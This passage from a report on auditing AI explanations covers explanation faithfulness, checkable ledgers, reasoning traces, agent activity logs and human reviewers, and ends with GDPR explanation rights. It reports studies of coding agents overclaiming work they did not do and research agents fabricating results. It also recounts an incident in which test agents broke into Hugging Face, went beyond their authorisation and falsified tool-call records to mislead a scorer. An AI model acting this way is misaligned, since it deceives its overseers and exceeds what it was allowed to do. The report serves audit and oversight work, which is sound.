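If models don't reliably report what influenced them, developers could train them to do so. Cheah and colleagues tried this with two eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They inserted either a single word or a hint about what the user believed into prompts. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to decide whether he did it to be helpful or to take credit. If inserting "secretly" changes the model's answer from being helpful to taking credit, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

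They compared two ways of training the model. In the first, they trained it on examples to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed its decision. In the second, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it mentioned an insertion that had changed its decision or left out one that hadn't.

Models trained in the first way became much better at detecting influence. For inserted words, the correlation between their yes-or-no answers and the truth rose from −0.01 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when Cheah and colleagues asked these models to explain a decision, the models still didn't mention the influences they could detect. Reinforcement learning improved the explanations themselves, whose correlations with the truth reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. If a model mentions the word in half of all cases, a correlation of 0.54 means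 that its explanation is right about the word's influence 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For hints about the user's beliefs, the paper reports the same two scores, 0.66 and 0.61, for both kinds of training, so the results for inserted words are a safer guide.

The improvement carried over to other sets of questions but barely to other kinds of insertion. After training on inserted words, Llama reached 0.18 on user hints. Training on hints did not help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A bank could therefore train its model to disclose the influences that auditors usually test for without training it to disclose others. An auditor who knew of such training would have to devise new kinds of insertion.

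The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they detected no influence, presumably because a short text is less likely to mention something irrelevant. Cheah and colleagues warn that the shorter explanations could omit context a human overseer needs. The researchers identified the influential insertions once, before training, and did not update that record as training changed the models. The models may have improved partly by shifting their decisions to fit the old record, and not only by explaining them better.

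Ordinary training may already make models' explanations somewhat more faithful. Mayne and colleagues applied their test to Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. Scores stayed flat or fell while the models learned from general text, then mostly rose when the developers trained the models to act as assistants, reaching 34% for the largest model. Other model families may behave differently.

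### Explanations with figures that must add up

Another approach is to make a language model state numbers that a program can check. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using language models to put computed explanations into plain words, with a verification step to catch errors. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) built a similar system for American high schools, described in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*.

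They began with a statistical model that estimates how much an advanced mathematics course would raise each student's chance of attending a four-year college. A second method divided each estimate into an average effect, contributions from the student's characteristics and a residual for whatever remained. A large language model turned these figures into prose, with a recommendation at the end. Finally, they trained a small language model on thousands of such texts until it could produce the estimate, the figures, the explanation and the recommendation by itself, from the student's data alone. For one student, the training material contained this ledger:

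| Item | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Average effect for all students | +0.2289 |
| Private school | −0.0463 |
| Above-average mathematics score | −0.0409 |
| Below-average socioeconomic status | +0.0382 |
| Expects to complete a bachelor's degree | +0.0306 |
| Mathematics score combined with school climate | −0.0156 |
| Residual | +0.0201 |
| Estimated effect | +0.2150 |

A program checks that the items add up to the estimate, that the prose gives each cited characteristic with its value and contribution, and that every number in the prose comes from the ledger. The last two checks catch a common failure, in which the prose misstates the contributions the model was given. Pan and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of credit-scoring explanations in which language models received correct attributions but sometimes reversed their signs, so a factor that had lowered a score appeared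 to have raised it.

The small model's explanations passed these checks in full for 98.8% of the 1,834 students it had not seen in training. But it recommended the course to all 34 of the students whom the statistical model advised against taking it. Its recommendations matched the statistical model's 98.1% of the time, the same rate that a program that always recommended the course would have achieved.

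Pan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true effects. In one, the course benefited 97% of students. The small model recommended the course to every student it would clearly have harmed, and 99.8% of the model's explanations passed the check of their figures. Most of these errors came from the statistical model, which had already recommended the course to 93% of those students. Roughly a quarter of the factors cited in the explanations did not actually influence the effect.

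A ledger with the wrong items can still add up, because the residual is whatever the other items leave over. Stating the residual is still better than hiding it, since an auditor can be suspicious of a large one. To check whether the items are right, she has to compare them with the statistical model. Pan and colleagues did this and found that the two agreed on the most important factor for 81% of students. This agreement shows that the small model copied its teacher well, but the auditor would still have to test the teacher.

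### Reasoning traces as evidence

A reasoning trace is not necessarily more faithful than an explanation written for the user. The trace may leave out something that influenced the decision, or the decision may not depend on the trace at all. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested for the second problem in 2023 by deleting parts of a trace or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed. If the bank's model still refuses an applicant after the auditor changes "debt is high" to "debt is low" in its trace, that line didn't determine the refusal. Cheah and colleagues take such studies to show that models do not reliably use their traces to decide.

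Traces were less useful than explanations for predicting a model's future decisions. Mayne and colleagues could extract complete traces only from the Qwen 3 models, and for all of these, predictors given the trace improved less than those given the explanation. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the useful information may have been harder to find in the traces. The prompt also asked the models to give the important factors in their explanations, but made no such request for the traces.

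More reasoning did not make explanations much more faithful. When Mayne and colleagues raised the amount of reasoning from none to high, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose slightly and GPT-5.2's did not change reliably. Across eight commercial models, explanations were very slightly less helpful when the reasoning traces were longer, possibly because harder cases produce longer traces and are also harder to predict.

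A trace can still contain a lead that the final explanation omits, such as a remark about an applicant's neighbourhood. The auditor can follow it up with queries, as she would with an unexpected input in a list of attributions. But the absence of such a remark is poor evidence that the neighbourhood didn't affect the decision. If the provider doesn't release complete traces, she may not know what the model wrote.

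The value of traces may also change from one model to the next. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, had become harder to monitor. An auditor who found traces informative in an earlier model should therefore test them again when the provider replaces that model. If the system also carries out tasks, she can compare the trace with an activity log, which the model did not write.

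## Comparing AI agents' reports with records of what they did

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using software tools, for example to search a database, open a file or send a payment. When it finishes, it usually writes a report of what it did and why. The software that runs the tools can keep an activity log of each action and its result, so an auditor can check what the agent says it did against a record the model didn't write. She can't check its reasons this way, because the log doesn't include them.

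### An insurance claim, sentence by sentence

Suppose that an insurer's agent handles a claim of £2,300 for a floor damaged by a burst pipe. The log contains these entries:

| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | Open claim form | Burst pipe, £2,300, five photographs attached |
| 09:02:15 | Open policy | Cover includes burst pipes |
| 09:02:31 | Open photograph 1 | Image |
| 09:02:34 | Open photograph 2 | Image |
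| 09:03:02 | Search earlier claims | One claim, in 2023 |
| 09:03:09 | Look up credit rating | "Poor" |
| 09:03:40 | Send payment of £1,150 | Accepted |

The auditor compares each sentence of the agent's report with these entries.

| Sentence in the report | Matching entry | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| "The policy covers burst pipes." | 09:02:15 | Confirmed |
| "I examined all five photographs." | 09:02:31 and 09:02:34 | False: it opened two |
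| "I compared the repair quote with local prices." | None | False, if the log is complete |
| "I paid the customer £1,150." | 09:03:40 | Confirmed |
| "I halved the payment because photograph 2 shows that the floor was already worn." | 09:02:34, for opening the photograph | No entry can confirm the reason |
| "The earlier claim played no part in my decision." | 09:03:02, for finding the claim | No entry can confirm this |

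The finding about local prices depends on the log covering every tool. If the agent could look up prices in a way that the logging software doesn't record, the missing entry doesn't show that the agent never looked them up.

The log can sometimes rule out a reason. If the agent had cited something visible only in photograph 4, which it never opened, the auditor would know the reason was false. Photograph 2 may have been why the agent halved the payment, since the agent opened it before paying. But the log would look the same if the agent had halved the payment because of the customer's credit rating.

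The report doesn't mention the credit rating. An auditor who only checked each sentence of the report against the log would miss this, so she also has to read through the log and note what the report leaves out. A program can do a rough version of this for large numbers of sessions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) translates an agent's plan, report and log into the same six types of action and then compares them. A comparison this coarse could reveal a missing payment but probably not a wrong amount.

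### How often agents misreport their work

Most measurements come from software development, where detailed records are easy to obtain. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five tasks that involved reviewing every file in a collection, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. Each model did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the tasks. The researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review, and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

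By this lenient measure, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs. A language model classified what the agents reported about the unopened files. The table gives the number of runs for five of the models and for all twelve.

| Model | Runs | Left a file unopened | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
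| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| All twelve models | 1,140 | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

The report was misleading in about 80% of the incomplete runs. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it usually didn't mention the gap, so checking its sentences one by one would have caught few of its misleading reports.

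Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that disclosed a gap in their review missed 77%, but their readers had been warned. These figures apply to demanding tasks, because smaller collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

Misreporting is also common in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 agent reports from real sessions with developers against the records of the work. In 162 of the reports (37%), the records contradicted or didn't support at least one claim. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the share of reports with a false claim could be lower.

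In a separate sample, Yang and colleagues studied 395 claims that agents had conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. By checking the claims against the records, the researchers could classify 339 of them, but not the other 56. Of the 339, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent reported that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy", but the successful check was of an older version. Another 12% were faulty technical explanations, most of which presented a guess about a cause as a fact. One agent blamed a particular component for an audio player's silence, although no test had isolated that component.

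Developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to summarise a prepared record of coding work that contains failures a user would probably miss. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to disclose them 3.7% of the time. This is far below the 59% of incomplete reviews in which Claude Opus 5 gave a misleading report, but Opus 5 had to do a long review and then describe it, which is a different task from summarising a prepared record. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", where subagents are other agents to which the model delegates parts of its work.

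OpenAI's 2025 model o3 made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI attributed these to training that had rewarded attempts for looking successful, and said it reduced the problem by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after this change, and found that the models' reports were misleading in 94% of incomplete runs.

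Agents that do scientific research also misreport their work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. It also describes agents that ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result, with little or no mention of the selection. Complaints from users suggest that misreporting also happens in everyday use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 cases in which agents misrepresented their actions, including one in which an agent claimed to have updated 15 files but had missed one of them.

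With a good log, however, even an unreliable report can save an auditor work, because it gives her a list of claims to look up. Yang and colleagues built a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to check claims against the log, guided by a list of common errors they had compiled. It found 87% of the claims that the researchers had judged false or unsupported, and 91% of the claims it flagged were among those. When they simply asked the same model to find such claims, it found 60%.

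### Investigating the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a model that OpenAI used only for internal research. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the records at its offices for six days. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

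The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of an unauthorised message board where the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited written reasoning. METR concluded from these that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

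The agents' reasoning added evidence about their motives. METR used AI to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and it found the two motives hard to separate. From the actions alone, an investigator might have assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. The reasoning also showed that agents often knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

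The record of actions wasn't fully reliable. Many agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts that agents had falsified entries for their own tool calls. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents openly discussed their plans to mislead the scorer in their reasoning, which they seemed to assume the scorer wouldn't read. Agents that expected an auditor to read their reasoning might have written something else.

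Several other gaps remained:

- The transcripts didn't give the time of each action. METR had to reconstruct the times, and it checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.
- The transcripts were too long to read in full, so METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.
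- METR couldn't query the internal research model, so it couldn't test whether the motives in the transcripts had really driven that model's actions.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published account. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it.

### What a usable record contains

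For the insurance agent, a record that avoided most of these problems would include:

- every input, including the instructions, the documents the agent opened and the results its tools returned
- the exact version and settings of the model and the surrounding software
- every tool call in full, including calls by subagents
- the time of each action
- any approval or correction by a member of staff

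The insurer also has to protect the record against later editing. A common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short string computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprintₙ = H(fingerprintₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs for which the function H gives the same result. If someone deleted the record of the 09:03:09 credit check, the fingerprints of the payment and every later entry would no longer match. The insurer could recompute all the fingerprints, so it should deposit the latest one with an outside party at regular intervals.

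This method can't detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it, as in the transcripts METR examined. The logging software therefore has to run where the agent can't interfere with it. The auditor should also compare some entries with independent sources, such as the insurer's bank statement for the payment of £1,150.

Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, argued in 2021 that accountability requires traceability, which includes records of how and why a system was built as well as what it did. For instance, an insurer whose AI agent can reduce payments without approval should be able to show who allowed this and what tests that person relied on. An activity log may show that the agent looked up a credit rating, but it can't show why the insurer gave it access to credit ratings.

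Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It sets minimum contents for these logs only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify fields such as the model version, and it doesn't require a record of reasons. The Act also requires providers and users to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

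An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The list includes pricing life and health insurance but not claims for damaged floors, so the agent in the example would probably fall outside Article 12.

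### Reasons recorded at the time and reasons given later

Suppose the customer complains three months later, and the insurer asks the agent why it halved the payment. The insurer may have replaced the model by then, so a different model would answer. Even the original model would have to work from the log and the complaint, and it could write a reason to suit both. A reason that the agent recorded at 09:03:35, five seconds before it paid, can't have been adapted to the complaint. It may also have influenced the payment, unlike a reason written afterwards.

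The earlier reason is therefore better evidence, but its timestamp shows only when the agent wrote it. The agent might have left out the credit rating then as well, and models don't reliably act on the reasoning they write down.

To test either reason, the auditor can restore the recorded inputs and the same version of the model, then run the claim 20 times with a poor credit rating and 20 times with a good one. She needs test versions of the tools so that the agent doesn't make real payments. If the agent usually pays £1,150 with the poor rating and £2,300 with the good one, the worn floor can't be the whole explanation. If the payments are about the same, she can repeat the test without photograph 2. She can't do any of this if the model is no longer available, so an insurer that wants to be able to test its agent's reasons has to keep the model as well as the log. This was the difficulty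 in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident.

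## How explanations affect the people who review decisions

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if its reader acts on it sensibly. A bank employee who reviews the loan model's refusals may find more of its mistakes when she has explanations, or she may just trust the model more. The extra trust is reasonable if the model is reliable enough to justify it. False assurance is confidence that an explanation has raised without evidence that it is justified. In experiments, it typically appears when readers accept more of a system's outputs but catch no more of its mistakes.

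Suppose that the employee reviews 100 decisions, 10 of which are wrong. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions she catches, out of 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Right decisions she overturns, out of 90 | 9 | 3 |
| Decisions she accepts | 85 | 93 |
| Decisions that are right after her review | 87 | 91 |

The explanations improve the final decisions because the auditor overturns fewer correct ones, so an experiment that measured only accuracy would show a benefit. But an auditor's job is to find mistakes, and she now misses six instead of four.

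### Accepting advice whether it is right or wrong

In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some participants saw only the model's estimates, while others also saw its formula. People who saw a formula with two inputs were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they didn't follow them more closely. Those who saw the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra figures had overloaded these participants.

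The bank's formula could distract a reviewer in the same way. While she checks that high debt accounts for the two lost points, she may not ask whether the debt belongs to the applicant.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues, also in 2021, chose tasks that people and an AI system did about equally well: judging whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. People who saw the system's recommendations and confidence levels did better than people or the system alone. Adding explanations didn't improve their results further. It made participants more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, which gave them false assurance when it was wrong.

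Two reviews of many such experiments found no clear average benefit from explanations. Max Schemmer and colleagues found in 2022 that people decided better with explained AI advice than on their own, but no better than with unexplained AI advice. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 studies in 2024 and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI systems performed together. These are averages, so explanations may still help on some tasks and do harm on others.

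### The cost of checking

In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 participants looked for the exits of mazes with advice from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations made the advice easier to check. How hard an explanation was to follow and how much money people could earn for correct answers also affected how often they accepted wrong ones. The researchers argued that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against what they stand to gain.

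A simple version of this reasoning applies to the bank's reviewer. Checking a decision is worthwhile for her if

c < p × L,

where c is the cost of the check, p is her estimate of the chance that the decision is wrong, and L is the loss if a mistake gets through. Suppose that a check takes £2 of her time, she thinks one decision in 50 is wrong, and a mistake costs £60. Then p × L is £1.20, and she accepts the decision unchecked. An explanation that cuts the cost of checking to £0.50 makes it worthwhile. But if the explanation is so convincing that she now thinks only one decision in 200 is wrong, p × L falls to £0.30 and she stops checking again. The model makes as many mistakes as before.

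A route drawn through a maze is easy to check because anyone can follow the line and see whether it reaches the exit. An attribution of −2 for debt in a credit decision is much harder to check, because the reviewer has to open the credit file to find out whether the debt is real and query the model to find out whether the attribution is faithful.

### Trust in a biased loan model

Bias against a group is harder to notice than a wrong turn in a maze, because a single decision rarely reveals it. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested 818 people, few of them experts in machine learning, on a model that recommended loans. The model had approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Participants each saw seven of its decisions with explanations, including the decisions for a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different answers.

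In the first part of the study, six groups saw the same decisions with different displays. Two of the displays were charts of SHAP values. The others included ELI5, a coloured table of each input's contribution, and ceteris-paribus profiles, which are graphs of how the output changes when one input changes. The researchers standardised the order and size of the contributions to compare the designs. The results table gives average scores on three separate scales, where a higher score means more of what the scale measures.

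| Display | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall chart | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force chart | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias accounted for most of this link. People who understood the model better perceived more bias in it, and those who perceived more bias trusted it less. Since the model was in fact biased, the explanations people understood best had the effect an auditor would want.

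Kaufman and colleagues ran three more experiments, each comparing two groups, to find out what caused these differences. They report Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit figures to the ceteris-paribus graphs | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
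| Explaining the biased model with extra graphs instead of a pared-down display | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The last row shows false assurance produced on purpose. Both displays showed the same model, and people understood it almost equally well with either, but those who saw the busier display perceived less bias and trusted the model more. The effect is small, but a bank that wanted less scrutiny could choose the busier display without saying anything untrue.

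The second row is a better test of detection because it compares reactions to a biased model with reactions to a fairer one. If the scores follow bell curves, a d of 0.33 means that a randomly chosen participant who saw the biased model would report more bias than one who saw the fairer model about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is a weak result for a model that approved men at 17 times the rate of women, although participants saw only seven decisions and never saw the approval rates.

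Some participants also called the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. Explanations that make people suspect fair and unfair models alike don't help an auditor tell them apart. Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with one kind of explanation for image models.

Self-interest affected trust far more than any display did. Participants trusted the model much more when they expected it to give them a loan, or thought it would be right to refuse them one (d = 1.26). An independent auditor has no such stake, so she might react differently. The study also measured trust only by questionnaire. Since bias against women is a familiar problem, seeing sex among the inputs may have been enough to make participants suspicious, while a postcode that stood in for race might not have been.

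### Faults that readers can see

Reviewers should find a fault most easily when the explanation states it outright. In *NOMATTERXAI*, Nguyen, Michels and colleagues (2024) present software that replaces words in a text with alternatives, such as "he" with "she", to show which words make no difference to a model's decision. For a user study, they changed the gender words in 500 online comments and measured the percentage of comments for which each of three models kept its decision. They then showed 120 online workers one sentence about each of two models, stating that model's percentage, and asked which model was less biased.

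For every pair of models, the workers chose correctly more often than chance. The published test statistics correspond to 29 out of 45 people for the first pair, 26 out of 36 for the second and 35 out of 39 for the third. Across all three pairs, a quarter of the workers chose the wrong model, even though the sentences they were shown contained the answer. People did best on the third pair, although its two models differed least in measured bias. Nguyen and colleagues had already discarded 29 other workers who answered too fast or failed an attention check.

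The researchers had in effect done the audit themselves by changing the words, and the workers only had to read the result. A feature attribution leaves more for the reader to interpret. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied models that detect hate speech and ran a small test with six annotators and 48 comments that mentioned race. The annotators saw how much each word had contributed to the model's decision and rated, from 1 to 5, how easy each explanation was to interpret and how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias.

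The researchers measured bias separately by replacing the words for one racial group with those for another and recording how much the model's output changed. The table shows how closely the annotators' bias ratings followed this measure.

| Explanation method | Ease of interpretation | Correlation with measured bias |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, size of effect only | 2.92 | 0.43 |
| Attention | 2.26 | 0.40 |
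| Occlusion, with direction of effect | 2.78 | 0.34 |
| KernelSHAP | 2.52 | 0.25 |
| Input × gradient, size only | 3.18 | 0.12 |
| Input × gradient, with direction | 2.44 | −0.08 |

Occlusion explains a model's output by removing each word in turn and recording how the output changes, while attention uses the weights that the model gives to words as it processes a text. The explanations that annotators found easiest to interpret were among the least useful for recognising bias, and the hardest were among the most useful. A company that chose explanations based on readers' preferences could therefore make bias harder to find.

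With so few comments, chance could account for many of the differences between methods. The test also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the explanations helped.

Other results from the same paper suggest that readers missed information in the explanations. When a program used only the attributions of words about race, the size-only version of input × gradient had a correlation of 0.49 with measured bias for one model and 0.32 for another. The annotators' correlation was 0.12 for the two models together. The calculations differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with Cardozo and colleagues' argument that explanations can contain more than people see in them.

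An auditor may not need the attributions even then. Wang and colleagues also tried using them to pick the fairest of several models. Replacing the words for racial groups in a sample of comments and comparing the outputs was more reliable than any attribution method, and often took less computing.

### Warnings about bias in parole decisions

An explanation can also describe the AI system's general bias, in the hope that people will correct for it. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 Americans without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole. The candidates' criminal histories came from real American records. The researchers used each history for Black and white men and women alike, so that the groups had the same rate of reoffending.

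Each participant decided some cases alone, some with a recommendation from an AI system, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the system's racial bias. The researchers calculated how much each person's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, and between men and women. They ignored the direction of the difference so that opposite biases wouldn't cancel out. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. Its last column gives the gap that chance alone would produce for someone who is right 60% of the time and treats both groups alike.

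| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 | 24 | 27 |
| With recommendation | 16 | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| With recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11 | 11 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But people made four times as many decisions with the charts as they did alone, and random differences between groups shrink as the number of decisions grows. An unbiased person who decides eight cases, four from each group, can easily be right about three in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 percentage points. The calculation suggests chance could explain nearly all of the reported improvement. The researchers say a simulation they ran before the study found that the unequal numbers had no significant effect. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in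 each condition would show whether the charts made decisions fairer.

Other results give little sign that the charts changed how people used the advice. Participants agreed with the system 59% of the time without the charts and 57% with them, not a significant difference. Their overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. They rated the system's usability 73 out of 100 without the charts and 65 with them.

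The design also couldn't test whether people detect bias. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and a random number generator had produced the charts, so there was no real fault to discover. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias in a chart 65% of the time and the disadvantaged group 60% of the time.

### Expertise and confidence

Expertise might protect readers from false assurance, because experts can recognise a strange reason and know what to check. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 people who work in human resources with 35 job seekers. Both groups used FairAware, a dashboard that summarises how fairly a system suggests vacancies to candidates. It shows four measures of fairness for each group of candidates, such as how often the system suggests a vacancy to them, and combines these into an overall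 score. The researchers generated the data on 10,000 candidates, with built-in biases related to age, gender and language.

Participants chose a characteristic, such as age, and had to name the group that the system disadvantaged most. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly, 14 answered incorrectly, and 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female". Those who spent longer on the task did better, and younger participants tended to do better too. Neither how well they understood the measures, which was tested, nor their experience in human resources made a difference.

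The dashboard shows the worst-scoring groups at a glance, so people could find the right one without knowing what the scores meant. Participants did poorly when tested on their understanding, with a median score of 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards. This would matter for tasks harder than finding the lowest score, such as deciding which measure of fairness suits the case, or when an auditor has to defend her conclusion against the provider's objections.

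People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their ratings of how well they understood the dashboard had a correlation of only 0.26 with their test scores, but 0.51 with their prior familiarity with fairness measures. That familiarity had no significant link with the test scores. Verheyden and colleagues warn that supposed experts may be the users most at risk of overconfidence. They recommend adding short comprehension questions to these tools, such as whether the overall score would rise or fall if one group's results got worse.

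The study had no group that worked without the dashboard, so it can't show how much the dashboard helped. Participants used it for about 17 minutes in a single online session, and their answers had no consequences. With more practice, they might have learned what the measures meant.

Kaufman and colleagues found a similar gap in the loan experiment, where how well people thought they understood the model correlated at 0.33 with their actual scores. They also cite earlier research in which machine learning practitioners trusted visual explanations too much and dismissed suspicious results. Professional training didn't solve the problem in medicine either. In a randomised study, explanations didn't protect clinicians from a biased model's advice.

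As far as the papers report, none of these experiments tested professional auditors or bank examiners. Most of the evidence concerns people who use AI advice or are affected by it, and auditors differ from them in ways that should help. Auditors are paid to find faults, so missing one has worse consequences for them. They usually have more than a few minutes, and if they can query the model, they can test a suspicious reason instead of judging how convincing it sounds. But auditors with hundreds of explanations to read may still be tempted to accept the ones that look familiar.

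To measure the effect on audits, researchers could give professional auditors a set of models, half of them with planted faults, and provide explanations to only some of the auditors. They would then compare the two groups on faults found, sound models wrongly criticised and time taken. If half of the auditors found a particular fault without explanations and 70% found it with them, then by the usual formula the experiment would need about 90 auditors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting 180 auditors is much harder than recruiting 818 people online, which may be why researchers have mostly tested the public.

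## Whether an explanation can show that one decision was wrong

The people a system judges also read its explanations, and they have a stronger motive than most reviewers to look for mistakes. They also know things an auditor doesn't. If a credit bureau has recorded someone else's debt under the name of the woman at (0, 1, 0), she is the most likely to notice. So explanations might support accountability even if no auditor reads them all. Some refused applicants would contest the bank's reasons, and a regulator who kept seeing the same complaint would learn where the model or its data are faulty. This works only if applicants can obtain the reasons and tell from them that something went wrong.

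### European rights to an explanation

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people rights over decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect them. If a company makes such a decision because it is necessary for a contract or the person has consented, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to human intervention and the right "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

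The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that last phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. A phone company refused the contract to a woman known as CK because a credit agency's automated assessment had rated her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given "equal weighting" to certain facts about her, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The Viennese court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

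The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and easily understood form. The word "actually" means that the explanation has to be faithful as well as plausible. Neither "a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, as a counterfactual explanation does.

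CK still can't necessarily check whether it is. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted the agency to give CK the data it used, the formula, the value it assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. The Court didn't require all this. It pointed out that people have a separate right, under the opening words of Article 15(1), to make sure that the data about them are correct.

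The agency had argued that further details were a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in each case. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. This matters most for audits, because it lets an independent body compare the explanation with the formula. But the process can take years. An Austrian court had ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to have that ruling enforced.

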